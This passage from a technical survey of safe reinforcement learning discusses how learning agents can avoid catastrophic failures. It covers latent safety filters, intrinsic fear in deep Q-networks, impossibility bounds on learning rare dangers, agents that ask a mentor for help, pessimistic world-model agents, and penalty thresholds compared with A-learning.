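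If a sensor misses something entirely, no calculation can recover it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a safety filter on a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With an ordinary camera, it failed to do so in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it always lifted the pan. A third filter used infrared images during training but only the ordinary camera afterwards. It also lifted the pan every time, apparently because it had learned that lifting helps, but it usually did so earlier than necessary because the ordinary camera couldn't show the temperature.

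In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling rice counted as a failure. Kim and colleagues compared a filter that used only a camera with one that also used a touch sensor, setting each filter's threshold to let through about 12% of spills. Both filters let through 14% of pours from a full bottle. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. The two bottles looked alike on camera, so the camera-only filter blocked most pours from either one.

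Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this kind of over-blocking. Modern robots often compress camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent. Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells, and consider filters that make a single decision for each cell. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe examples, a filter that accepts no unsafe example has to refuse at least this share of the safe ones:

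$$D = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

The proof is that the filter has to refuse every cell that contains an unsafe example, including the safe examples in that cell. Suppose three cells contain 50, 30 and 20 safe examples, and 0, 1 and 9 unsafe ones. The filter then has to refuse the second and third cells, which contain half of the safe examples, and it refuses 30 of those because of a single unsafe one. A-learning has the same limit if each state has one feature, because each feature-action pair is then a cell.

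Three designs were tested on a simulated ball that had to reach a goal in a maze without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The filters in this test could make distinctions within cells, and each accepted about 2% of unsafe actions.

| What the filter uses | Minimum refusal share $D$ | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| the planner's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
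| a latent for planning and safety together | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| a separate latent for safety alone | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

With no filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate safety latent. The planner's latent left out the block, although the block was visible in the images, and the shared latent kept little more information about it. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the planner's latent put both scenes in the same cell every time. The shared latent did this for 98% of the pairs and the separate safety latent for 9%. A second network can recover information missing from the first one's latent only if the camera recorded it.

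### Neural networks that forget danger

Deletions in A-learning are permanent. Neural networks lack this permanence because all their estimates depend on shared weights, so training on new experience can change what a network learned from old experience.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes an early form of this problem in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning. The network typically trains on a store of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, new experience gradually replaces the old until the store contains none. Nothing then stops the estimates for dangerous states from drifting upwards, and the agent eventually returns to them. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it disappears from the store along with the catastrophe.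 Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the data.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the dangerous ones stay in its store permanently. Q-learning then moves its estimates towards

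$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in dangerous states at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, a perfect fear network lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

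On a one-dimensional toy problem, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped having catastrophes within 14 runs, while ordinary deep Q-networks kept having them. When balancing a pole on a cart, an ordinary network typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while the more successful agents with fear had a few hundred. The less successful ones recognised danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues extended the warning period to 20 moves. As with the car and the wall, the agent has to recognise danger before it leaves the safe set.

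Results on Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, were mixed. In Asteroids, fear led to higher scores and fewer lost lives. In Seaquest, agents with fear scored higher but lost lives about as often as without it. They seemed to lose fewer at first, then more in exchange for points. Fear is only subtracted from reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it, but no reward can restore a pair that A-learning has deleted.

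*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues the work on fear as an internal signal, drawing on psychological research into how people acquire conditioned fears and how these fears fade. The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues also supports the idea of a separate network for danger, since adding safety labels to the planner's own training changed little. But their networks didn't keep learning during use, so the experiment tested what a network leaves out rather than what it forgets.

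A network that stops learning can't forget, but it also can't learn from new failures. Shperberg and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping a table of catastrophic state-action pairs outside the learner. This works only if the agent recognises a recorded state when that state recurs, which is difficult with camera images because two images are almost never identical. The table then has to group similar images, and a group that contains both safe and dangerous situations again leads to over-blocking.

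## How many failures learning takes, and what to do when one is too many

A-learning makes at most one mistake for each feature-action pair, but the last mistake can come arbitrarily late. Ameloot therefore gives the algorithm no stopping condition. Every run reaches its fixpoint, but in general nobody can tell that it has. An agent that has deleted no pairs for a long time may have finished learning, or it may not have met the next danger yet.

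### A fixpoint that nobody can detect

Suppose an agent has taken some action 10,000 times without a signal. If the action produced a signal once in 1,000 tries, the agent would almost certainly have received one. But there is about a 90% chance that a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have produced none. In general, $n$ tries without a signal rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about $3/n$. Some positive rates always remain possible, and any of them would make failure certain in the long run.

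A run can also show in finite time that no strategy exists for a start state, because the state becomes blocked, but it can't show that one does exist, because the agent may yet delete the state's remaining actions. Ameloot suggests two uses for A-learning given this limitation. Someone who has already proved that a strategy exists can run the algorithm to construct one, which may be less tedious than programming it by hand. Someone who doesn't know whether a strategy exists can run it as a preliminary search and study whatever remains for ideas towards a proof.

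Occasionally a proof that a strategy exists also shows that the agent has reached the fixpoint. In the second version of the three-state example, the agent ends up with the single pair $(0,a)$. If somebody has proved that the start state has a strategy, A-learning cannot delete the last action there, so the agent has finished. But in most tasks many pairs survive for a long time, and the proof doesn't identify which of them are dangerous.

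### Why no number of tries is enough

Yang and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm, including A-learning, can avoid this difficulty under a common definition of successful learning called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. After $N$ observed transitions, the algorithm must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, produce a policy whose chance of meeting the objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. $N$ may grow at most polynomially in the number of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, and the same formula for $N$ must work in every environment.

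Their theorem concerns objectives written in linear temporal logic. An algorithm can PAC-learn such an objective if and only if the objective is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run has met it. For example, "avoid state q for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "never reach q" and "eventually never reach q again" are not. The theorem therefore rules out a PAC guarantee both for Ameloot's criterion and for the stricter goal of never failing at all.

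Two small environments show why. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. One action moves it to state h with probability $p$, the other moves it to state q with probability $p$, and otherwise it stays in g. It can never leave h or q. The environments differ only in that $a_1$ is the action leading to h in the first and $a_2$ is in the second. The objective is never to reach q. An agent that always takes the action leading to h succeeds with probability one, and an agent that always takes the other action fails with probability one.

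Until the agent has seen a move out of g, the two environments look identical, and it can only guess. The probability that $N$ tries reveal such a move is at most

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 tries reveal it about 1% of the time. Yang and colleagues derive the number of tries that any algorithm needs:

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

To choose correctly with a probability of 90%, the agent needs at least 1.6 million tries. No fixed number of tries is enough for every $p$, because a small enough $p$ always requires more. Restarts don't help either, since the theorem holds even for an agent that can try any action in any state on demand.

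With a finite horizon the problem disappears. Suppose the agent only has to avoid q for the next 1,000 steps, and $p$ is again one in a million. Even the wrong action then leads to q with a probability of only about 0.1%, so a wrong guess does almost no harm. Dangers that are too rare to show up in training are also too rare to matter much before the deadline. Without a deadline, a one-in-a-million chance per step leads to q just as surely as a one-in-ten chance, though it usually takes longer.

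Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on the two environments, with the objective of eventually reaching h. They varied $p$ from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 and gave the algorithms between 10 and 100,000 samples. For every $p$, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of $p$ required more samples. A user who doesn't know $p$ therefore can't tell whether an algorithm has had enough samples.

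A-learning fails as few times here as an ignorant agent can. Suppose that entering q produces an aversive signal and that somebody returns the agent to g whenever it reaches h or q. The agent deletes the harmful action the first time that action leads to q, so it fails exactly once. But if it chooses at random and $p$ is one in a million, it makes an average of two million choices in g before this failure. Nobody can put a limit on the waiting time without knowing $p$.

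### Time limits that depend on the rarest event

Castellano and colleagues (2021) nevertheless prove that an agent can find every unsafe action in finite expected time. Their simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines where each action is pulling an arm and there are no states to track. An unsafe arm $a$ does damage with probability $\mu_a$ on each pull, and a safe arm never does. The agent pulls the remaining arms at random and discards an arm the first time it does damage. This procedure is A-learning with a single state and a single feature.

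An unsafe arm lasts $1/\mu_a$ pulls on average before its first damage, so the expected number of unsafe pulls is at most

$$\sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

If two of ten arms are unsafe and each does damage on 5% of its pulls, the agent makes at most 40 unsafe pulls on average, 20 for each unsafe arm. Only two of those pulls do damage, because the agent discards each unsafe arm the first time it does damage.

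The agent also spends time on safe arms. While all ten arms remain, a random pull does damage with a probability of 1 in 100, so finding the first unsafe arm takes 100 pulls on average. With nine arms left, one of them unsafe, the probability is 1 in 180, so the second takes another 180. That makes 280 pulls in all. For $K$ arms, $M$ of which are unsafe with a damage rate of at least $\mu_{\text{low}}$, the same reasoning gives

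$$E[T] \le \frac{1}{\mu_{\text{low}}} \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \frac{K-i}{M-i}$$

Castellano and colleagues then simplify this sum to a logarithm, which would give about 216 pulls for the ten arms. That step uses an inequality in the wrong direction, so the correct figure is 280.

If the two unsafe arms did damage once in a million pulls instead of once in twenty, the agent would still suffer damage only twice. But it would make 2 million unsafe pulls on average and 14 million pulls altogether.

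For Markov decision processes, where damage may come some steps after the mistake, Castellano and colleagues prove the bound

$$E[T] \le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tests until the agent has found every unsafe state-action pair, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment. The lag $L$ measures how long the consequences of a mistake can take to appear. It equals the number of rounds in which the trimming procedure removes states to find the safe set. For the car driving towards the wall, the lag is 3.

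The car has 55 states and three actions, and its moves are deterministic, so $\rho$ is 1 and the bound is about 3,400 tests. On the icy road, where braking fails one time in ten, $\rho$ falls to 1/10. The lag rises to 11, because a car in state (10, 1) crashes only if its brakes fail eleven times in a row. This raises the bound to about 101,000 tests. If the brakes failed once in a million attempts, the bound would be about 10 billion. Castellano and colleagues admit that the bound is loose, and it holds only if the agent can test any pair on demand, so it is mainly useful for showing what makes learning slow.

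The bound also puts a number on their argument that safe actions are easier to find than the best ones. With discount factor $\gamma$, the number of samples that they cite for learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 100 million, whereas the corresponding factor for safety, $(L+1)/\rho$, is 120 on the icy road. The safety factor is much smaller when every danger is fairly common, but $1/\rho$ has no upper limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the safety factor becomes the larger of the two once $\rho$ falls below about 1 in 8 million. An agent that must never fail has to account for an event that rare, whereas an agent that maximises discounted reward to within $\varepsilon$ can overlook it.

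These bounds are consistent with the impossibility theorem because they depend on the smallest positive transition probability, $\rho$. Every environment with finitely many states and actions has such a $\rho$, so its expected learning time is finite. But no single number of tries is enough for all environments, because $\rho$ can be arbitrarily small. In the two environments with states g, h and q, the smallest probability is $p$ or $1-p$, and as $p$ shrinks, the bound grows in proportion to $1/p$.

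Someone who knows a lower limit for $\rho$ can therefore state a learning time in advance. Yang and colleagues mention a 2014 algorithm that has a PAC guarantee under this condition. With such a limit, the agent can also tell when learning is over. Suppose the agent with ten arms knows that every unsafe arm does damage on at least 5% of pulls, but not how many arms are unsafe. In the worst case, four arms are unsafe and the agent needs 330 pulls on average. Castellano and colleagues multiply the expected time by $1+\log(1/\delta)$ to get a number of pulls that suffices with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 99% certainty, this comes to about 1,850 pulls, after which the agent can stop looking for unsafe arms.

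Testing can't establish a limit such as "No fault in these brakes is rarer than 1 in 10,000", because the claim covers faults that nobody has seen. Testing can't establish that there are no faults for the same reason. The limit has to come from knowledge of the mechanism, as it does for dice. Ameloot's tasks may have no such limit. They have no probabilities and may have infinitely many states, so a harmful action can be tried any number of times without causing a failure.

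### When the first failure is the last

So far the agent has always been able to fail and try again. A-learning restarts after every failure, and the bandit still gives rewards after it has done damage. Requiring only that failures eventually stop is sensible only if the agent can continue after each one. For a surgical robot or a car with passengers, the first failure may be irreparable, so limiting the agent to a finite number of failures is not enough.

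Suppose the first crash wrecks the car for good. If a wrecked car produces no further signals, the agent never fails again and therefore counts as optimal. The designer can prevent this by putting every action of the wrecked car in $\Omega$, so that the agent fails forever and doesn't count as optimal. But without a restart, the agent still can't use what it learned from the crash.

Standards based on reward can have the same loophole. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that some of them compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent that has caused an irreversible catastrophe then counts as successful if it does as well as is still possible.

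An example called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the underlying problem. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Trying either action would reveal the answer, but the agent would then be stuck with the result. Refusing to explore doesn't solve the problem, because the untried action may be the good one. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

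Plaut and colleagues group earlier work by the assumption it uses to avoid this problem. Most of it assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, either because someone resets it from time to time or because it can get from any state to any other. A-learning belongs to this group. A smaller body of work gives the agent enough knowledge from the start, such as the exact safety rule or a policy known to be safe. The shields described earlier are similar, because they are computed from a model of the environment. A still smaller group lets the agent ask for help.

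### Asking instead of trying

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has a mentor. At each step $t$ the agent observes a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in this situation, and the agent does that. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the probability that the step passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through $T$ steps is then

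$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The chain rule of probability gives this product whether or not the steps are independent. The agent never observes the chances $\mu_t$, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe has happened. It can therefore learn only from the mentor.

Mistakes lower the product much more than they lower the usual objective, which is a sum. Learning theorists measure an algorithm by its regret, the gap between its performance and that of some reference policy, and normally require only that the average regret per step go to zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does very well by that measure. But if each mistake carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the agent has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and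 they require total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero, since an agent that always asks is of little use.

In the example with states g, h and q, an agent without a mentor may need millions of tries to find out which action leads to q, but it would need to ask only once if it had a mentor who knew the answer.

That agent keeps returning to the same state, however, and in practice no two situations are exactly alike. The agent has to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues make this possible with an assumption that they call local generalisation. Let $\pi^m(x)$ be the action that the mentor takes in situation $x$, with situations written as lists of numbers. Then for some constant $c$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

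$$\left|\,\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\,\right| \le c\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left side is the change in safety if the agent, while in $x$, does what the mentor would do in $x'$ instead of what the mentor would do in $x$. The right side is the distance between the two situations, multiplied by $c$. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually call for the same decision, and if they don't, the change in risk should be small. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails for a description that records only the size, but it may still hold for a richer description that places the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $c$ or the description, but it must be able to measure how far its situation is from earlier ones.

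Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of questions goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, the largest possible value. So in some environments the mentor is perfectly safe, but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even when each situation is a single number drawn at random between 0 and 1.

The proof divides this interval into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and the other is harmless at the section's borders but slightly risky in the middle. The safe action is set independently for each section, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out which action is safe in another. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. In at least 9,000 sections it asks nothing and can only guess. With $c = 1$, a wrong guess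 carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and these small risks add up, leaving it a chance of roughly 1 in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

In this construction the mentor's behaviour has no pattern. The positive theorem of Plaut and colleagues rules out such cases by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The class of policies that brake whenever the distance is below some threshold has VC dimension 1, because a policy that brakes at the longer of two distances must also brake at the shorter one. The theorem requires a finite VC dimension and situations that don't concentrate too heavily in a small region. An adversary may choose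 the situations freely if the class also has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement that even the threshold policies don't meet.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following, and picks one of them at random according to the weights.
2. It looks up the action that this policy recommends and checks whether the mentor has ever shown that action in a similar enough situation.
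3. If so, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks.
4. From time to time it also asks at random, and it lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.

The weights make mistakes rare, and the check keeps the harm from each one small, because a wrong action is always one that the mentor chose in a nearby situation. With both, the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor go to zero as $T$ grows.

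The regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question both go to zero slowly. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, then over $T$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret falls like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For $n = 1$ and a million steps, the regret is 0.01 and the agent asks on 10% of steps. For $n = 10$, the regret is about 0.5 and the agent asks on 72% of steps. A camera image takes thousands of numbers to describe, so for realistic inputs the theorem is more useful for showing that both quantities eventually fall than for guaranteeing a usable level of safety.

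The theorem also gives a separate guarantee for each finite lifetime $T$, not one that holds forever. The agent chooses its similarity threshold according to $T$, and a longer planned lifetime requires more caution from the first step. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor's own policy would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent has nothing better to imitate. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no almost perfectly safe mentor, it may be better not to pursue it.

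### Earning reward without restarts

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve little else. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible mistakes and no restarts. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each continues from wherever its own actions lead. If the mentor goes to Heaven, where the reward is 1 per step, and the agent goes to Hell, where it is 0, the agent's regret is $T - 1$ however well it behaves in Hell.

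They prove that nearly the same algorithm brings both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to zero. Surprisingly, the agent can ignore reward entirely. It never observes the chances $\mu_t$, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. In the proof, we can therefore count it as a catastrophe whenever the agent ends up somewhere that the mentor's action would not have taken it. An algorithm that avoids every kind of catastrophe almost as well as the mentor must also avoid this kind, so it visits much the same states as the mentor and collects much the same reward. If the agent's regret for catastrophes is at most $R$, its regret for reward is at most $(T+1)R$.

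The assumption of local generalisation now also applies to the environment's transitions. If the agent uses the action the mentor took in a similar state, the probabilities of the next states can change only a little. This excludes a cliff edge where one centimetre is the difference between standing and falling, unless the state description places the two sides far apart.

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The number of questions over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. This is a slight improvement, but with ten numbers describing each state ($n = 10$), the agent would still ask on more than half of a million steps. The agent also has to see the full state, know the class of policies and measure similarity perfectly. Measuring similarity perfectly amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, which remains an open problem in machine learning.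 The difficulty appeared in the experiments with safety filters, where some networks did not distinguish scenes that differed only in the position of an obstacle.

### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a mentor differently. Instead of measuring similarity, its agent considers a large set of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions, and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until together they cover a fixed share $\beta$ of its belief, for example 95%, and follows the policy with the best worst case among those models.

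This pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets the mentor act. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, then calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor takes the next action. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

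The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ within a certain limit of computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time, over its whole life, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially assigns to the true world-model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ is the initial probability of a second world-model divided by $w(\mu)$. This second model is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which all reward stops forever.

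As long as $E$ has not happened, both models predict every observation equally well, so no evidence can count against the twin. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers. The worst-case value of causing $E$ is therefore zero, so the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor. Like the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues, this argument starts from the fact that an agent cannot distinguish two environments that differ only in something it has never seen. Their learner has to guess which environment it is in, while the pessimistic agent acts as if it were in the worse one.

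Nobody has to specify $E$ in advance, or even know what it is, whereas Ameloot's designer has to arrange a signal for every kind of failure. But the agent cannot tell good unprecedented events from bad ones, so it avoids the good ones too, unless the mentor causes them first. The required pessimism can also be extreme. If the agent initially gives the true model a probability of 1%, and the twin is a tenth as likely, a 99% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.99999$. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action would reduce the pessimism needed, because the agent would have more confidence in the true model when it starts choosing actions itself.

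Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability one, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's and the probability that the agent hands control to the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, although one earns twice as much as the other. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time.

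The results on performance hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how long learning takes. The calculation is also intractable for any class of models rich enough to be interesting, and the agent must give the true world-model nonzero probability from the start. Plaut and colleagues chose local generalisation partly to avoid these demands, since measuring a distance is much easier than updating beliefs about every possible world.

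### What each approach assumes

| Approach | What someone has to provide | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A-learning (Ameloot) | correct signals and a restart after each failure | if every start state has a strategy, failures stop at some unknown time |
| Barrier learning (Castellano and colleagues) | correct signals and the freedom to test any state-action pair | the agent finds all unsafe pairs in a finite expected time, which depends on $\rho$ |
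| Asking when unfamiliar (Plaut and colleagues, 2024) | a safe mentor, a measure of similarity and a known, simple class of policies | over $T$ steps, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor as $T$ grows |
| The same with reward (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | the same, with a fully visible state | the average reward per step approaches the mentor's |
| Pessimism (Cohen and Hutter) | a mentor, a set of models that includes the true one and unlimited computing power | the agent probably never causes an unprecedented event, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor |

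The approaches that use a mentor don't need restarts, but they still depend on someone's trial and error. A driving instructor knows how much distance a car needs partly because other people have crashed. If nobody has that experience, as with a new kind of machine, there may be no safe mentor to ask.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become careful about food after food poisoning. Their model doesn't include such experiences, but Ameloot's does. A designer can attach an aversive signal to a near miss and have a supervisor take over at that point, and the takeover serves as the restart.

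However, the supervisor has to take over early enough. Suppose a human driver brakes whenever the car has a speed of 3 and less than 5 metres left. Stopping from that speed takes only 3 metres, but this rule can still fail to prevent a crash. In state (9, 3), the car has 9 metres left, so the driver doesn't brake. If the agent accelerates there, it reaches (5, 4), where a crash is unavoidable. To be sure of preventing the first crash, the driver has to take over in every state from which a single action could leave the safe set. Someone therefore has to know roughly where the edge of the safe set lies before the agent starts to learn.

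## Comparison with maximising reward

An agent that maximises reward will also avoid failure if each failure reduces its reward enough. Many designers rely on this, subtracting a penalty for every failure and leaving the learning algorithm unchanged. Ameloot used a task with one state and two actions to argue against relying on estimates of reward.

### An action that keeps changing

Both actions lead back to the same state. Action $a$ always earns +1. Action $b$ earns +5 the first $n$ times the agent uses it, −10 the next $n$ times, and keeps alternating this way forever. The −10 stands for a failure. Ameloot ran Q-learning on this task with $n = 800$, a constant step size of 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.5, and made the agent alternate between the two actions.

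The estimates never settled, and in Ameloot's words the agent "will never make up its mind". During a good stretch, the estimate for $b$ approaches the solution of $Q = 5 + 0.5\,Q$, which is 10, and the estimate for $a$ approaches 6. During a bad stretch, the estimate for $b$ approaches −9 and the estimate for $a$ approaches 2. After each change, two bad outcomes are enough to lower the estimate for $b$ below the estimate for $a$, and five good ones raise it above again.

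But over time $b$ earns −2.5 per use on average, so an agent with accurate averages would choose $a$, as the failure-avoidance criterion requires. The problem is the constant step size, which gives outcomes more than 16 uses old only about 1% of the weight. An agent that kept a plain running average would rank $b$ above $a$ for the first 1,090 uses of $b$ and below it after that. By then it would have failed 291 times, whereas A-learning deletes $b$ after the first failure.

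Ameloot knew that a shrinking step size can make estimates converge. He objected that it makes learning harder over time, that nobody may know how fast to shrink it, and that the convergence proofs don't establish what the estimates will be at any particular time. These are fair criticisms of the algorithms, but they aren't objections to maximising reward as a standard.

The simulation also forced the agent to keep using $b$. Without exploration, an agent that always took the action with the higher estimate would have dropped $b$ permanently during the first bad stretch, even with the constant step size. An agent that knew the rule would earn the most reward, and never fail, by using $b$ exactly 800 times and then $a$ forever. Continuing with $b$ would earn less, because another 800 failures would lose more reward than the next 800 good outcomes could regain.

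### When the average favours failure

A small change makes the two standards favour different actions. Suppose that $b$ earns +5 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, independently each time. Its mean reward is now 3.5, so an agent that maximises reward uses $b$ forever and fails about once in ten steps. The failure-avoidance criterion still requires $a$. Better estimates don't prevent these failures, since they only make the agent more certain that $b$ has the higher mean.

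Malfaz and Salichs (2011), in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, start from the problem that Q-learning can't learn to avoid a risky action if its results are good on average. Their example is parachuting, which usually goes well but occasionally does damage.

A designer might respond by making failure more expensive. If $b$ fails with probability $q$ and each failure costs $L$, then $b$ is worse than $a$ when

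$$5(1-q) - qL < 1, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad L > \frac{4}{q} - 5$$

For $q = 0.1$, the loss has to exceed 35. If $b$ fails once in 1,000 uses, the loss has to exceed 3,995, and if it fails once in a million, nearly 4 million. No single loss is large enough for every $q$. To choose one, the designer needs to know a positive lower limit on $q$, and an agent needs the same knowledge to tell when it has finished learning.

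If the step size is constant, the agent can return to $b$ even when the penalty is above the threshold. Suppose $b$ fails once in 1,000 uses and the penalty for each failure is 4,000, just above the threshold. With Ameloot's settings, a failure lowers the estimate for $b$ by about 1,000. If the agent keeps exploring, 20 good outcomes in a row, which have a 98% chance, raise the estimate above that for $a$ again. The agent then returns to $b$ until the next failure.

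### A penalty that is large enough

Rare events are not a problem in deterministic systems, because no failure depends on chance. *Safe Value Functions* proves that some finite penalty is then always enough, under the main assumption that a system fails within a fixed number of steps, $T_f$, after leaving the safe set. Failure ends the run, so no more reward follows.

By the theorem, if the penalty exceeds some threshold $p^*$, any policy that maximises discounted reward minus penalties never fails from a state in the safe set. It also earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does not reduce this reward, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty.

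The proof compares the two sides of the border. Outside the safe set, the agent has to pay the penalty within $T_f$ steps, so its prospects get worse without limit as the penalty grows. Inside, a safe policy pays nothing, so its value doesn't depend on the penalty. At some point leaving the safe set becomes worse than staying, whatever reward the agent could pick up on the way out. The paper gives an explicit penalty that is sufficient:

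$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

- $R_U$ is the highest reward per step outside the safe set. Multiplied by the fraction after it, it limits what the agent can earn between leaving and failing.
- $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action whose next state is outside the safe set, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest for one whose next state is inside.
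- $V_{\min}$ is the value of the worst safe state, when the agent acts as well as it safely can.
- The factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ makes up for discounting, which shrinks the penalty by the time it arrives.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a worst safe value of 0, the thresholds are:

| Discount factor | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 23 | about 2,150 |
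| 0.99 | about 13 | about 68 |

A short-sighted agent needs a huge penalty if failures take a long time to arrive, because it gives little weight to what happens 50 steps ahead. The paper therefore advises designers to penalise the earlier of two events when one leads inevitably to the other. For the car approaching the wall, this would mean applying the penalty as soon as it is too late to brake, if the designer can recognise that moment.

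The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one may also work. How much smaller depends on the rest of the reward. In one example, a simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching the desired equilibrium, any positive penalty was enough. A second version gave a reward of 1 for being near the right distance, whatever the satellite's speed. The satellite could then collect reward even when failure was already unavoidable, so the penalty had to be at least 111.

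If the penalty for failure is the only reward, any positive penalty is large enough. A policy that never fails then has value 0, and every other policy has a negative value. From a state in the safe set, an agent that maximises this reward therefore also meets Ameloot's criterion. The two standards differ in such states only because reward usually depends on other things as well.

The theorem extends to systems that continue after a failure, but the penalty threshold is higher because the agent can still earn reward afterwards. It doesn't cover agents that store their values in a neural network, where the penalty outside the safe set can distort the values inside it. Whether any finite penalty is enough in that case is an open question. Very large penalties can also discourage exploration and cause numerical problems, so designers have reason to stay close to the smallest penalty that works.

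### Chance and tolerated risk

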